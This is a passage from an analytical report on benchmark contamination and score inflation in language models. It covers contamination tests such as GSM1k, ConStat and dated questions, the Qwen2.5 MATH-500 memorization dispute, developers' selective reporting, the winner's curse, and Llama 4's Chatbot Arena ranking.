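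That conclusion goes too far because the audit compares the missing-word results, which averaged 47.4 percent correct, with the 0.002 percent expected from picking words at random. Good readers can often supply a missing word in a sentence they have never seen, and language models learn to predict words. Reproducing the exact wording of a hidden wrong answer is a stricter test. The average on that test was 14.2 percent, though some of those answers may also have been guessable.

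DeepSeek-R1's results look like a fault in the experiment. It answered 29.2 percent of the original questions correctly, when guessing among four options would give 25. It supplied none of the missing words, while the other models supplied at least half. The researchers believe the model stored the ideas in MMLU without the wording, but a simpler explanation is that their software could not read its answers properly. Excluding DeepSeek-R1, the models reproduced 17 percent of hidden options exactly, with about 15 percent for the two closed models and 18 percent for the three open-weight ones. That difference is too small, and the models too few, to suggest that either group has seen more of the test.

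The web search and the masked-options experiment rank MMLU's four subject areas in the same order, with science and mathematics first, and Reddy M and Karmakar consider this agreement strong evidence. The rewording experiment doesn't fit this pattern. Accuracy fell by only 5.1 points in mathematics but by 19.8 in ethics, although ethics belongs to the humanities, which had the lowest rates in the other two experiments.

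The audit lacks a baseline from questions the models can't have seen. If the models could fill in 40 percent of the missing words in newly written questions, a rate of 47 percent on MMLU would be weak evidence that they had seen the benchmark. Reddy M and Karmakar recommend a follow-up with at least 100 to 200 new questions in each field, matched for difficulty and written after the models' training data ends.

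## Finding contamination by comparing old, new and reworded questions

With the kind of baseline that the MMLU audit lacked, researchers can estimate inflation directly:

inflation = score on exposed questions − score on equivalent unexposed questions.

This method needs only a model's answers, so it works for both closed and open-weight models. The comparison is valid only if the unexposed questions are as hard as the exposed ones, because harder questions make a clean model look contaminated and easier ones hide contamination.

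Researchers have three ways to get questions that a model has not seen. They can write a new test that imitates the style and difficulty of an old one, use questions published after the model's training data ends, or alter old questions by rewording them or changing their numbers.

### How large a drop has to be

Suppose a model answers 85 percent of 1,200 old questions correctly and 78 percent of 1,200 new ones. The drop is 7 points, with a standard error of

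√(0.85 × 0.15 / 1,200 + 0.78 × 0.22 / 1,200) = 0.016, or 1.6 points.

A 7-point drop of more than four standard errors is too large to attribute to chance, but the new questions may be harder. Suppose a reference model that can't have seen either test drops by 5 points. That leaves 2 points for contamination to explain. The standard error of this remainder is about 2.2 points, because it combines the errors of two drops. The 95 percent range therefore runs from about −2 to 6 points, so the comparison can't establish whether contamination contributed to the drop.

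More reference models help only a little. Averaging ten of them would cut the standard error to about 1.7, because the error in the tested model's own drop remains. With one reference model, each test would need nearly 6,000 questions before a 2-point remainder became statistically significant. (These figures treat the models' errors as independent. Models tend to fail on the same questions, so the real error is probably somewhat smaller.)

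### GSM1k, a newly written twin

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, the best-known example of a new test written to match an old one, in this case GSM8K. Human annotators were shown three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones that took a set number of steps to solve, without help from a language model. Other annotators then solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded any problem where the answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed all the checks. The researchers kept 1,205 of these, choosing them so that the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K, because large numbers are harder for models.

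The researchers also tested whether GSM1k was equivalent to GSM8K. Annotators who saw one GSM1k problem among four from GSM8K picked it out 21.8 percent of the time, compared with the 20 percent expected from guessing. Other annotators solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.1 GSM8K problems, so GSM1k may be slightly easier. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which were trained before GSM8K existed, did about equally well on both tests. But both models are weak at arithmetic, so their scores might not have revealed a moderate difference in difficulty.

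The largest drop in score from GSM8K to GSM1k was 8 points. Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models dropped at almost every size, while GPT, Gemini and Claude models dropped little or not at all. With about 1,200 questions, a single drop has a standard error of up to 2 points, so the largest of many drops is partly due to chance. The pattern across model families is stronger evidence of contamination than any single drop.

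Models whose scores dropped could still solve many of the new problems. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but solved over half of them. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score did not drop. Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the training data for only its largest model, so Zhang and colleagues lean toward thinking that stronger models learn enough arithmetic to solve the problems without leaked answers.

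Scores tended to drop more for models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Of all the models, the base version of Mixtral-8x22b gave the text the lowest probability and the instruction-tuned version gave it the highest, yet their scores dropped by similar amounts. The Llemma models' scores hardly dropped, even though their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data. A drop can also have other causes, such as training on similar problems or choosing the model version that scores best on the benchmark.

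### ConStat and the correction for difficulty

In *ConStat*, Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024) object that GSM1k came without a statistical test and that small differences between GSM1k and GSM8k may explain some of the drops in score. Their method uses 20 reference models and a hypothetical model that guesses at random, instead of the single reference model in the example above.

1. Run all the reference models on the old test and the new one.
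2. Sort the scores on each test and pair them by rank, so that the fifth-best score on the new test corresponds to the fifth-best on the old. Draw a smooth curve through the pairs.
3. Use the curve to predict the tested model's old score from its new score.
4. Subtract the prediction from the actual old score. The remainder is the estimated inflation.
5. Repeat this with random samples of the questions and reference models to see how much the estimate varies.

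In one illustration, a model scores 60 percent on the new test, which corresponds to 37 percent on the old one. It scores 72 percent on the old test, so the estimated inflation is 35 points. Subtracting the new score from the old one would give only 12 points, because the new test is easier.

This corrects for difficulty because a harder test also lowers the reference models' scores, so the curve already includes that drop. The curve also allows the drop to vary with ability. A slightly harder test may lower a mid-range model's score by ten points and lower the score of a model near the ceiling by only two.

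To validate ConStat, Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev leaked half of a benchmark to each of 61 small models and used the other half to measure the true inflation. When newly generated questions served as the comparison, ConStat detected 98 percent of the contaminated models, and its estimates of inflation were close to the true values. The best rival detector found 71 percent, even though the researchers had tuned it on clean questions that an auditor would not normally have.

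ConStat's results on real models partly agree with those from GSM1k. It estimated 8 points of inflation on GSM8K for Mistral 7B, with a lower bound of 4.5. It also found about 8 points for Llama 3 70B on ARC, a science test, and about 6 for Yi-34B on ARC and HellaSwag. But it found no significant inflation for Phi-2 using new questions like those in GSM8K.

When the researchers compared GSM8K with MathQA, a different mathematics test, Phi-2's score appeared to be inflated by 39 points. They suspect that the format caused most of this, because MathQA required the model to choose an option immediately, while GSM8K let it reason first. A poor match between tests can therefore produce more apparent inflation than most real leaks do.

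ConStat measures only inflation beyond that of the reference models, which may be contaminated themselves. This limitation matters less for a capability gap than for a single score, because only differences in inflation distort a gap. Soft contamination is a more serious problem. Olmo 3's gain on MuSR extended to questions it had not trained on, so a new benchmark built the same way as MuSR would probably have shown no drop in score.

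### Questions dated after training

Competitions supply new questions every year, so nobody has to write imitations of the old ones. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems a year. It used human results to correct for difficulty, treating a score that beats 90 percent of contestants in one year as equivalent to a score that does so in the other. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 edition than their 2025 scores predicted. QwQ-Preview-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, scored about 40 points higher than predicted. The discrepancy was much smaller for HMMT, a less prominent competition.

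Chance could explain a gap of 10 points but not one of 40, because for a model that scores around 80 percent, the difference between two sets of 30 problems has a standard error of about 10 points. The models all answered the same 60 problems, so the fact that so many erred in the same direction is weaker evidence than it seems. The 2024 problems may also have suited models better than people. The 2025 problems were not all new, since the researchers found similar versions of eight of them online, mostly of the easier ones.

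Models have since become too good at these competitions, and MathArena has retired them. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes the replacement, monthly tests based on new mathematics papers. It reports that a model's scores on editions from before and after its release are almost always very consistent. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the test in which each question has a single final answer. The last column is the odds of a correct answer in October divided by the odds in August.

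| Model | August 2026 | October 2026 | Change in points | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.5 | 90.4 | −6.1 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.0 | 79.8 | −6.2 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 82.5 | 83.0 | +0.5 | 1.04 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.9 | 45.7 | −19.2 | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 43.9 | 38.3 | −5.6 | 0.79 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro's 19-point drop could be a sign of contamination. Its weights came out on November 4, so Moonshot could have trained it on the August papers, and the October papers are less likely to be in its training data. But three of the other four models also dropped, which suggests that the October questions were harder. With 57 questions in the August edition and about 50 in the October edition, Kimi's drop has a standard error of almost 10 points. Measured in odds, GPT-6.1 Sol fell further than Kimi. On a companion test, in which models have to prove false claims,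 Kimi and GPT-6.1 Sol each lost about 6 points between August and October, and Gemini 4 Argon lost 14. These results give no good reason to think that the scores of Kimi, the best open-weight model, are more inflated than those of its closed rivals, although tests this small would reveal only a large difference.

The benchmark LiveCodeBench collects programming competition problems, which are also dated. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) compares a model's scores on problems from the 160 days before and after its training cutoff, the date when its training data ends. It then subtracts the same difference for models whose cutoffs are later than all the problems, since only changes in difficulty should affect that difference. DeepSeek-V3-0324 scored 5.1 points higher than expected on the older problems, with an interval from −1.3 to 11.5. The researchers then repeated the calculation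 with false cutoff dates. The excess was larger for false cutoffs in April and May 2024 (7.9 and 10.3 points) than for the real one in July, so they did not claim to have detected a leak at the cutoff.

Simpler comparisons are less conclusive. *Perish or Flourish?* (2026), a study of functional programming, found that GPT-4o's success rate was lower on tasks from after its training cutoff than on earlier ones, falling from 52.0 to 32.8 percent in Java and from 35.8 to 21.6 percent in Scala. It stayed low and stable in OCaml and Haskell, which are rarer on the web. Contamination would explain this pattern, but so might harder new tasks, because the OCaml and Haskell scores were already low and had less room to fall.

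A model can also score lower on newer questions because its knowledge is out of date. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), a test built from medical cases, 32 of 38 models scored lower on cases published after their cutoff than on the full set. The largest drop, for Moonshot's Kimi K2, was 4 points. The paper attributes the drops to both contamination and outdated medical knowledge, and comparing scores by date can't separate the two.

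Many developers don't disclose when their training data ends. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on code written by language models, found no stated cutoff for models from DeepSeek, Qwen (Alibaba's model team), Z.ai or Moonshot, which make many of the leading open-weight models. Some models have two cutoffs. Nvidia pretrained Nemotron 3 Ultra on data up to September 2025, then trained it further on data up to May 2026. Evaluators can avoid relying on cutoffs by using only questions published after a model's release, but they must then wait for enough of them to appear.

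In software repair, researchers can also compare familiar projects with less familiar ones. *Beyond Passing Tests* cites an experiment in which models had to name the faulty file from the problem description alone. Their accuracy was up to 76 percent on SWE-bench Verified and up to 53 percent on other projects. Some of that difference may come from the models knowing popular projects well rather than from having seen the test.

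*SWE-rebench* (2025) continuously adds new repair tasks and runs every model in the same simple agent framework with the same prompts. The shared framework matters because developers often report scores from software tuned to their own model. Subtracting a SWE-rebench score from a developer's score would count the benefit of that tuning as contamination.

Scores on the old test are now too close to the maximum for such comparisons to show much anyway. *SLR-Eval* (2026) reports that the best result on SWE-bench Verified rose from 79.2 percent in December 2025 to 97 percent in September 2026. At 97 percent, a system fails only 15 of the 500 tasks, so it must pass at least 67 of the roughly 82 that OpenAI found faulty, either from memory or by guessing what the hidden tests require.

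### Reworded and altered questions

Rewording a question seems to be the surest way to keep its difficulty the same, but it misses much of the score inflation. None of ConStat's reference models did significantly worse on paraphrases than expected, although several did worse on new questions. The researchers also deliberately contaminated some models with GSM8K. For those that failed the paraphrase test, estimated inflation was on average 2.3 times as large with new questions as with paraphrases, because the models had learned something about each problem that didn't depend on its wording.

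Rewording can also make a question ambiguous or wrong. Reference models largely correct for this, since a flawed question lowers their scores too, but they can't correct for an advantage that only one model has. Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev warn that questions written by a language model are probably easier for that model, and GPT-4o gained almost 9 points on its own paraphrases in the MMLU audit. Automatically refreshed tests have similar problems. For *MMBench-Live*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) generated 5,900 new questions to match an older test of image understanding, and a manual check found that about 4 percent of the answers were wrong. The average scores of six models on the two versions had a correlation of 0.89, but the correlation for individual tasks was only 0.52. A matched test can therefore be good enough for ranking models overall but unreliable for measuring inflation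 on a particular skill.

When questions are altered more heavily, a drop in score may reflect either contamination or brittle skill, where a model can apply a method only in its usual form. *AlgoBench* (2026) changes programming problems so that a model has to adapt a known algorithm. It also sorts them by year, which helps separate the two explanations. The scores on altered problems here are calculated from the published gaps.

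| Year of original problem | GPT-4o on originals | GPT-4o on altered versions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 82.4 | 44.2 | 38.2 |
| 2024 | 63.8 | 40.7 | 23.1 |

*AlgoBench* interprets the gap between scores on original and altered problems as the amount of apparent performance that memorization could explain. But GPT-4o scored 23 points lower on altered 2024 problems than on the originals, which it should not have seen because its training data end in October 2023. Brittle skill or harder variants must explain most of that gap. The gap was 15 points larger on 2020 problems, and contamination is a better explanation for this difference. GPT-4o scored about the same on the altered problems from both years, so the older problems don't seem to have been much easier in themselves.

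Brittle skill is a weakness that users may care about more than contamination. But it would also lower an uncontaminated model's score on altered problems, so the drop does not measure how much contamination inflated the original score.

### The dispute over Qwen2.5 and MATH-500

A puzzling result in reinforcement learning led to one of the clearest differences found between old and new questions. In 2025, researchers trained Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its score on MATH-500 still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. With random rewards, Llama and Olmo models improved little or got worse.

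Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that Qwen had memorized the test. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, they gave models the first 60 percent of each problem and counted how often the models completed the rest word for word.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 edition | 0% | 0% |

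Qwen also gave the right final answer to 53.6 percent of the incomplete MATH-500 problems but only 2 percent of the incomplete LiveMathBench problems. Ability can't explain this, because the missing text usually contains information needed for the solution. Llama's results show that the endings of MATH-500 problems are not easy to guess.

The researchers then trained Qwen on randomly generated arithmetic, which it could not have memorized. Correct rewards improved it steadily, while random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable gain. They concluded that random rewards had worked on MATH-500 by getting the model to recall memorized answers. They also found that much of the apparent gain came from adapting to the prompt format, since before training, the model did far better without the official chat template.

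Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, accept that the leak is a valid concern but don't think it explains the gains. They tried random rewards on reasoning puzzles that neither Qwen nor Llama could complete from partial text. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 27.2 to 53.6 percent and Llama 3.1 8B from 60.4 to 69.2 percent. Random rewards mostly failed on tasks the models were weak at, so the researchers argue that such training brings out skills a model already has.

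*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also rejects the contamination explanation. In its experiments, a strong Llama model improved with random rewards, while a weaker Qwen model that had probably been trained on MATH-500 improved less. This suggests that contamination isn't sufficient for random rewards to help. It doesn't show that contamination is unnecessary, because the models from which the strong Llama was derived also showed signs of having been trained on MATH-500. The puzzle results are better evidence that contamination is unnecessary.

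*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of memorization inside the model. As Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained with incorrect rewards, it assigned higher probability to the MATH-500 answers but got worse at predicting the full text. The researchers traced the recall to a few middle layers, where strengthening or weakening certain neurons could raise or lower performance on contaminated questions. The newer Qwen3-8B also completed partial problems from memory, but Llama and Olmo did not.

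*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, describes the cause of the gains as unresolved because the studies used different models, prompts and training settings. The evidence that MATH-500 was in Qwen2.5's training data is much stronger and doesn't depend on how the dispute about rewards is resolved. But none of these studies measured how much the leak inflated Qwen2.5's own score on the test, which would require a new test that matches MATH-500 in content and difficulty.

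## Choosing which scores and model versions to publish

Developers choose which benchmarks to report, which settings to run them with, and which of several versions of a model to release. Selecting for high scores in any of these choices can raise a model's apparent ability, even if every published score is accurate and free of contamination. Developers can also keep a model unreleased, which hides all its scores.

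### Which benchmarks to report

Suppose a developer compares its new model with a rival on eight benchmarks. The new model's scores differ from the rival's by +4, +3, +1, 0, −1, −3, −6 and −8 percentage points, so it is 1.25 points behind on average. If the announcement includes only the first four benchmarks, the new model appears to lead by 2 points. Another lab could reproduce all four published scores, because the distortion comes from leaving out the other four.

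Developers have plenty of room to choose which scores to highlight when they announce a model. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) catalogs the benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when they announced 139 models in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks it found, 63.2 percent appeared in only one developer's announcements and 38.5 percent in only one announcement. Even the most common, AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements. LiveCodeBench was the most popular benchmark in announcements of open-weight models but ranked 14th for closed models, so announcements often don't allow a direct comparison between the two groups.

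Developers may have different customers in mind, and they drop old tests as scores saturate, so this variety doesn't prove that they hide bad scores. The study also left out the longer technical documents that accompany many models, which may contain some of the missing scores. Baack and colleagues think developers probably run more benchmarks internally than they highlight, but outsiders can't see the rest.

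An index like Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index avoids the problem because one organization runs every test on every model. A fitted index can be computed from an incomplete table of scores. The scores that Ho and colleagues used cover less than a fifth of the possible combinations of model and benchmark.

A fit works well with some kinds of missing scores. If a developer reports only easy tests, the fit uses other models' results to estimate how easy they are, so high scores on them raise the model's estimated ability less. It fails when a developer picks the tests on which its model did unusually well for its ability. The fit treats each score as the expected score plus an error, on the assumption that a model's errors roughly cancel out. If the developer withholds the scores with negative errors, the remaining errors are mostly positive and inflate the model's estimated ability.

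In the example, suppose the rival scores 50 percent on all eight benchmarks, and that the benchmarks all have the same difficulty and a slope of 0.1 on the ECI scale. With all eight scores, the new model averages 48.75 percent and is half an ECI point behind the rival. With only its four best scores (54, 53, 51 and 50 percent), it averages 52 percent and is 0.8 points ahead. Nothing about those four published scores would look suspicious.

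Selective publication can also hurt developers that publish all their scores. If most developers publish their score on a test only when their model does well, the test looks easier than it is, and a low score on it counts against a developer more than it should.

Statisticians have methods for correcting this kind of selection, but they need information that benchmark tables lack. *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) applied a standard method, the Heckman correction, to results from Papers with Code, a website that collected scores from machine learning papers. The correction jointly estimates how good a score is and how likely researchers are to report it. To separate the two, it needs a variable that affects whether a score is reported but not how good it is, and the table had none. In 8 of 13 attempts, the estimated correlation between the two reached its limit of plus or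 minus 1, a sign that the method had failed. The remaining estimates differed in the direction of the bias. The paper suggests that page limits or dataset release dates might supply the missing information.

Missing scores make estimates of models' abilities less predictive even when nobody hides bad results. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) took results from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, and deleted scores in patterns copied from real reporting. The correlation between the models' estimated abilities and their scores on tests not used in the estimates fell from 0.23 to 0.08. Because the deletions did not depend on how good the scores were, this drop reflects lost information and does not measure bias from cherry-picking.

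Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may cherry-pick the scores they report. For most benchmarks, it reduces this risk by using its own results and those of independent leaderboards, which are published whether they are good or bad. Most of the benchmarks for which it still relies on developers are so easy for current models that they don't affect the fit much, so cherry-picking should have little direct effect on the ECI gap between today's leading models. Independent leaderboards can still introduce some selection, for instance if their operators test only models that look promising.

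### Which settings to report

The same model can get very different scores depending on how long it reasons, which tools it has and how many attempts it gets. Suppose a model has a 40 percent chance of solving each task on any one attempt. It will score about 40 percent with one attempt per task, but about 92 percent if a task counts as solved when any of five attempts succeeds. Both scores are valid, but comparing one model's single-attempt score with another's five-attempt score would be meaningless.

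*The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) compares the tables that four companies published when they announced new models in the first days of September 2026. On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, the announced scores were 75.4 percent for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, 74.1 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 73.7 for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 67.4 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. These scores are not directly comparable because the companies tested their own models in different ways. They also took many of their rivals' scores from leaderboards or from each other's announcements. When two companies published scores for the same older model, the scores sometimes differed greatly.

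| Benchmark | Model | Anthropic's table | Meta's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 | Claude Opus 5 | 75.4 | 68.3 |
| AutomationBench | Claude Opus 5 | 26.9 | 50.3 |
| AutomationBench | GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6 | 46.7 |

On AutomationBench, Claude Opus 5 leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 7.3 points in Anthropic's table and by 3.6 in Meta's. Combining Anthropic's score for Opus 5 with Meta's score for Sol would put Sol almost 20 points ahead. Meta gave both rivals much higher scores than Anthropic did, so the discrepancy doesn't look like an attempt to make competitors seem weak. Marie thinks the companies probably used different benchmark versions, software, tools, budgets or scoring rules.

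Marie does not object to reusing a published score if the test conditions were the same. But a developer could search for the best configuration for its own new model and compare the result with older scores that rivals got at lower settings. This would make each new model, whether open-weight or closed, look better against its predecessors than it is.

Test settings can change a model's score by several points or more. According to *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), repeating a test with identical prompts can change a score by 1 to 3 points, and using different test software can change it by more than 5. Epoch AI found larger effects from the scaffold, the software that gives an AI agent its instructions and tools. Switching scaffolds changed scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from Moonshot. The Chinese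 developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference between its own interface and the standard one on tau-bench, another agent benchmark.

The number of tasks used from the same benchmark can also vary. OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because of technical problems. A model that solved 70 percent of those 477 tasks and failed the other 23 would score 66.8 percent on the full benchmark.

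Open-weight models have another source of error, because many companies host them and some do it badly. Epoch AI ran the same models through different hosts and found cut-off answers, lower length limits than advertised and failed requests. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* cites Epoch AI's charts, in which Z.ai's GLM-4.6 scored around 80 percent on GPQA Diamond with some hosts and below 40 percent with others. Epoch AI counted failed requests as wrong answers in this experiment. It normally avoids doing so in its published scores, so the errors in those should be much smaller. But any that remain will mostly lower the scores of open-weight models and make the gap look too large.

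For the ECI, Epoch AI keeps a model's highest score on each benchmark across all hosts and settings, provided the model's name and release date are the same. This discards a low score caused by a bad host if the model has also been tested on a good one. The rule is meant to capture the upper end of a model's capabilities, but the scores it keeps may not all come from one setting. If a model scores 70 and 60 percent on two tests at low effort, and 68 and 75 percent at high effort, the fit uses 70 and 75. A model tested at many settings also has more chances of a lucky score.

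There is some evidence that developers report their scores accurately. Epoch AI compared published GPQA Diamond scores for eight leading models from 2024 and 2025 with its own results, and none differed significantly. For the seven models with scores reported by their developers, those scores were 1.1 points higher on average, with a standard error of about 1 point, so chance could explain the difference. The comparison could not have detected an exaggeration of less than about 4 to 6 points for any one model. The result is reassuring about simple multiple-choice tests like GPQA Diamond, which leave developers few settings to adjust, but less so about agent benchmarks. It also doesn't cover scores that developers didn't publish.

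### Which version to put forward

Near the end of training, a developer usually has several candidate versions of a model. If the developer tests them all and releases the one with the highest score, that score will tend to be too high. This upward error, called the winner's curse, arises when someone reports the highest of several noisy measurements.

Suppose that n versions are equally good, and that each measured score is the true score plus a random error. The errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard error s. Any single score is right on average. But if there are ten versions, the chance that at least one scores more than one standard error too high is 1 − 0.841¹⁰, or 82 percent. The average error of the highest score is

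expected excess = s × n × ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(n−1) dx,

where φ is the normal density and Φ(x) is the probability that one error is below x standard errors. The factor Φ(x)^(n−1) is the probability that all the other errors are also below x. The result is 0.56 standard errors for the best of two versions, 1.54 for the best of ten and 2.00 for the best of 27. The usual 95 percent margin is 1.96 standard errors on either side, so on average the score of the best of 27 overstates the truth by the whole width of its margin.

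The excess is smaller if all the versions answer the same questions, because they share some of the luck. A set of questions that happens to suit one version will probably suit the others too, and this shared luck doesn't affect which version scores highest. If the errors in the versions' scores have a correlation of r, the excess is √(1 − r) times what it would be with independent errors, so a correlation of 0.75 halves it.

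When the versions really do differ in quality, only part of the winner's lead is luck. If their true scores vary with a standard deviation of t, the share of the lead that comes from luck is, on average,

luck share = s² / (s² + t²).

With s = 1 and t = 3, luck accounts for a tenth of the lead, and the rest is real improvement. Users get that improvement if the developer releases the version it tested.

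The winner's curse affects leaderboards even when nobody withholds results, because readers pay most attention to the top model. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the size of this effect on a SWE-bench Verified leaderboard with 173 entries. They repeatedly drew 268 tasks at random, with replacement, from the benchmark's 500 and ranked the entries again on each sample. Each time, they measured how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on all 500 tasks. They then multiplied the average excess by √(268/500), or 0.73, because chance affects scores more in a smaller sample.

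The two leaders were tied at 79.2 percent, and the estimated excess was 0.9 points. The top score on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimate ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. To test the method, Xu and colleagues ranked models on half of each benchmark's tasks and checked the leader on the other half. Their correction cut the average error in the top score from 2.38 points to 0.73. They note that keeping a benchmark private does not remove the bias, because the bias comes from having a limited number of tasks.

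The gap between open-weight and closed models is the difference between two such top scores, so it is distorted when one is inflated more than the other. Suppose the best closed model is the top scorer of five equally good models, the best open-weight model is the top scorer of ten, and each ability estimate has an independent standard error of 2 ECI points. On average, the top closed score is then about 2.3 points too high and the top open-weight score about 3.1 points too high, which makes the gap look about 0.8 points too small.

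### Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of choosing between versions comes from Chatbot Arena, a website that opened in May 2023 and has since been renamed LMArena and then Arena. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Arena turns these votes, which it calls battles, into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400)).

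The Arena rating model has the same form as one-parameter item response theory, with an opponent in place of a question. A model with a 100-point lead should win 64 percent of its battles, and one with a 10-point lead should win 51 percent. Epoch AI leaves ratings of this type out of the ECI because the index needs scores between 0 and 1, so a distorted Arena rating does not affect the ECI directly.

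In April 2025 Meta released its open-weight Llama 4 models, and one of them, Maverick, took second place on the Arena. The version tested there differed from the one people could download. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that the tested version was customized for human preference. LMArena released more than 2,000 of its head-to-head battles and added the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd, according to TechEdt's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

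The Arena can optionally adjust for the length and formatting of answers. The Decoder reported that this adjustment moved the experimental version only from second place to fifth, so it seems to have accounted for little of the difference between the two versions. People who assumed that the downloadable model ranked second would have thought that open-weight models had almost caught up with the best closed ones.

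### The Leaderboard Illusion

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) published a broader critique of the Arena, *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They combined several datasets covering 2 million battles, 243 models and 42 developers, mostly from January 2024 to April 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models competed on the Arena, and they say their experience of submitting models led to the study.

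*The Leaderboard Illusion* found that some developers privately tested many models on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models' answers. Developers could enter unreleased models under anonymous names, see their ratings and withdraw any they did not want to publish. From about 5,800 of these comparisons, collected between January and March 2025, the researchers identified 10 private versions from Google and 27 from Meta, the latter in the month before Llama 4 came out. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for image tasks. The researchers found none from academic labs and concluded that only some developers knew they could test many versions at once.

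Singh and colleagues then simulated a developer that tests many versions, with an average true rating of 1200, and keeps the best. In the paper's summary of this experiment, 10 versions raise the highest rating by about 100 points, but in the main text, 20 versions raise it by only about 50. If the ratings are normally distributed, these figures require standard deviations of 65 and 27 points, so they can't come from the same simulation.

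They also submitted real models. Two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B received ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B received 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. The margins of error were around 20 points, so the 17-point difference between identical copies is unremarkable. The 38-point difference between the two 32B versions is about 2.2 standard errors and probably reflects at least some real difference in quality.

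The winner's curse formula gives the amount a developer could gain from luck alone. When a model faces evenly matched opponents with well-known ratings, the standard error of its Arena rating is about 347 / √votes, which is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000.

| Equally good versions tested | Excess in standard errors | Excess after 1,000 votes each | Excess after 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
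| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

### Arena's reply

Arena replied that private testing produces a much smaller bias, about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and that the bias disappears as new votes come in. Its estimate is close to the 14 points in the table. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena objected that the simulation just drew numbers from a normal distribution, and that the spread the researchers chose determined the result. The paper now describes simulating individual battles and fitting ratings to them, so the researchers may have revised the simulation in response, which might also explain the conflicting figures.

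The note's more important objection is that the simulation mixes luck with real differences between versions, and that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. The arithmetic supports Arena here. If testing 20 versions gives a 50-point advantage, luck explains only about 3 of those points when each version has 3,000 votes, or about 8 when each has 1,000, and the rest is a real advantage in winning votes.

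A model can win more Arena votes without being more capable. The experimental version of Maverick presumably won more votes than the downloadable one, and this had little to do with the downloadable model's capability. Choosing the best of many versions by Arena rating is a form of hill-climbing. The winning version's rating accurately reflects how much Arena users will like the released model, but it may overstate the model's general capability.

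Arena also pointed out that it had published ratings only for publicly available models. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, found this unconvincing. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025), he argued that a developer can still test dozens of versions, release the one with the highest rating and not disclose the others. He wanted a footnote on each leading model stating how many versions its developer had tested and what they had scored. Readers could then estimate the winner's curse.

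The two sides also disagreed about whether access was fair. Arena said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as capacity allowed. It also said it had tested nine versions for Cohere since January 2025. Singh and colleagues count four private versions from Cohere on the main leaderboard, all submitted for the study. Arena's count includes image models, which may explain the difference.

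### Unequal access to data

Developers also learn from the Arena what its users ask and which answers they prefer. Singh and colleagues estimate that closed models received 61.4 percent of the data, with about 20 percent each going to OpenAI and Google. Another 29.7 percent went to 83 open-weight models, and 8.9 percent to 41 fully open-source ones, whose training data or code are also public. A single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34 percent of a day's battles, while no model from Reka, a smaller company, exceeded 3.3 percent on any day.

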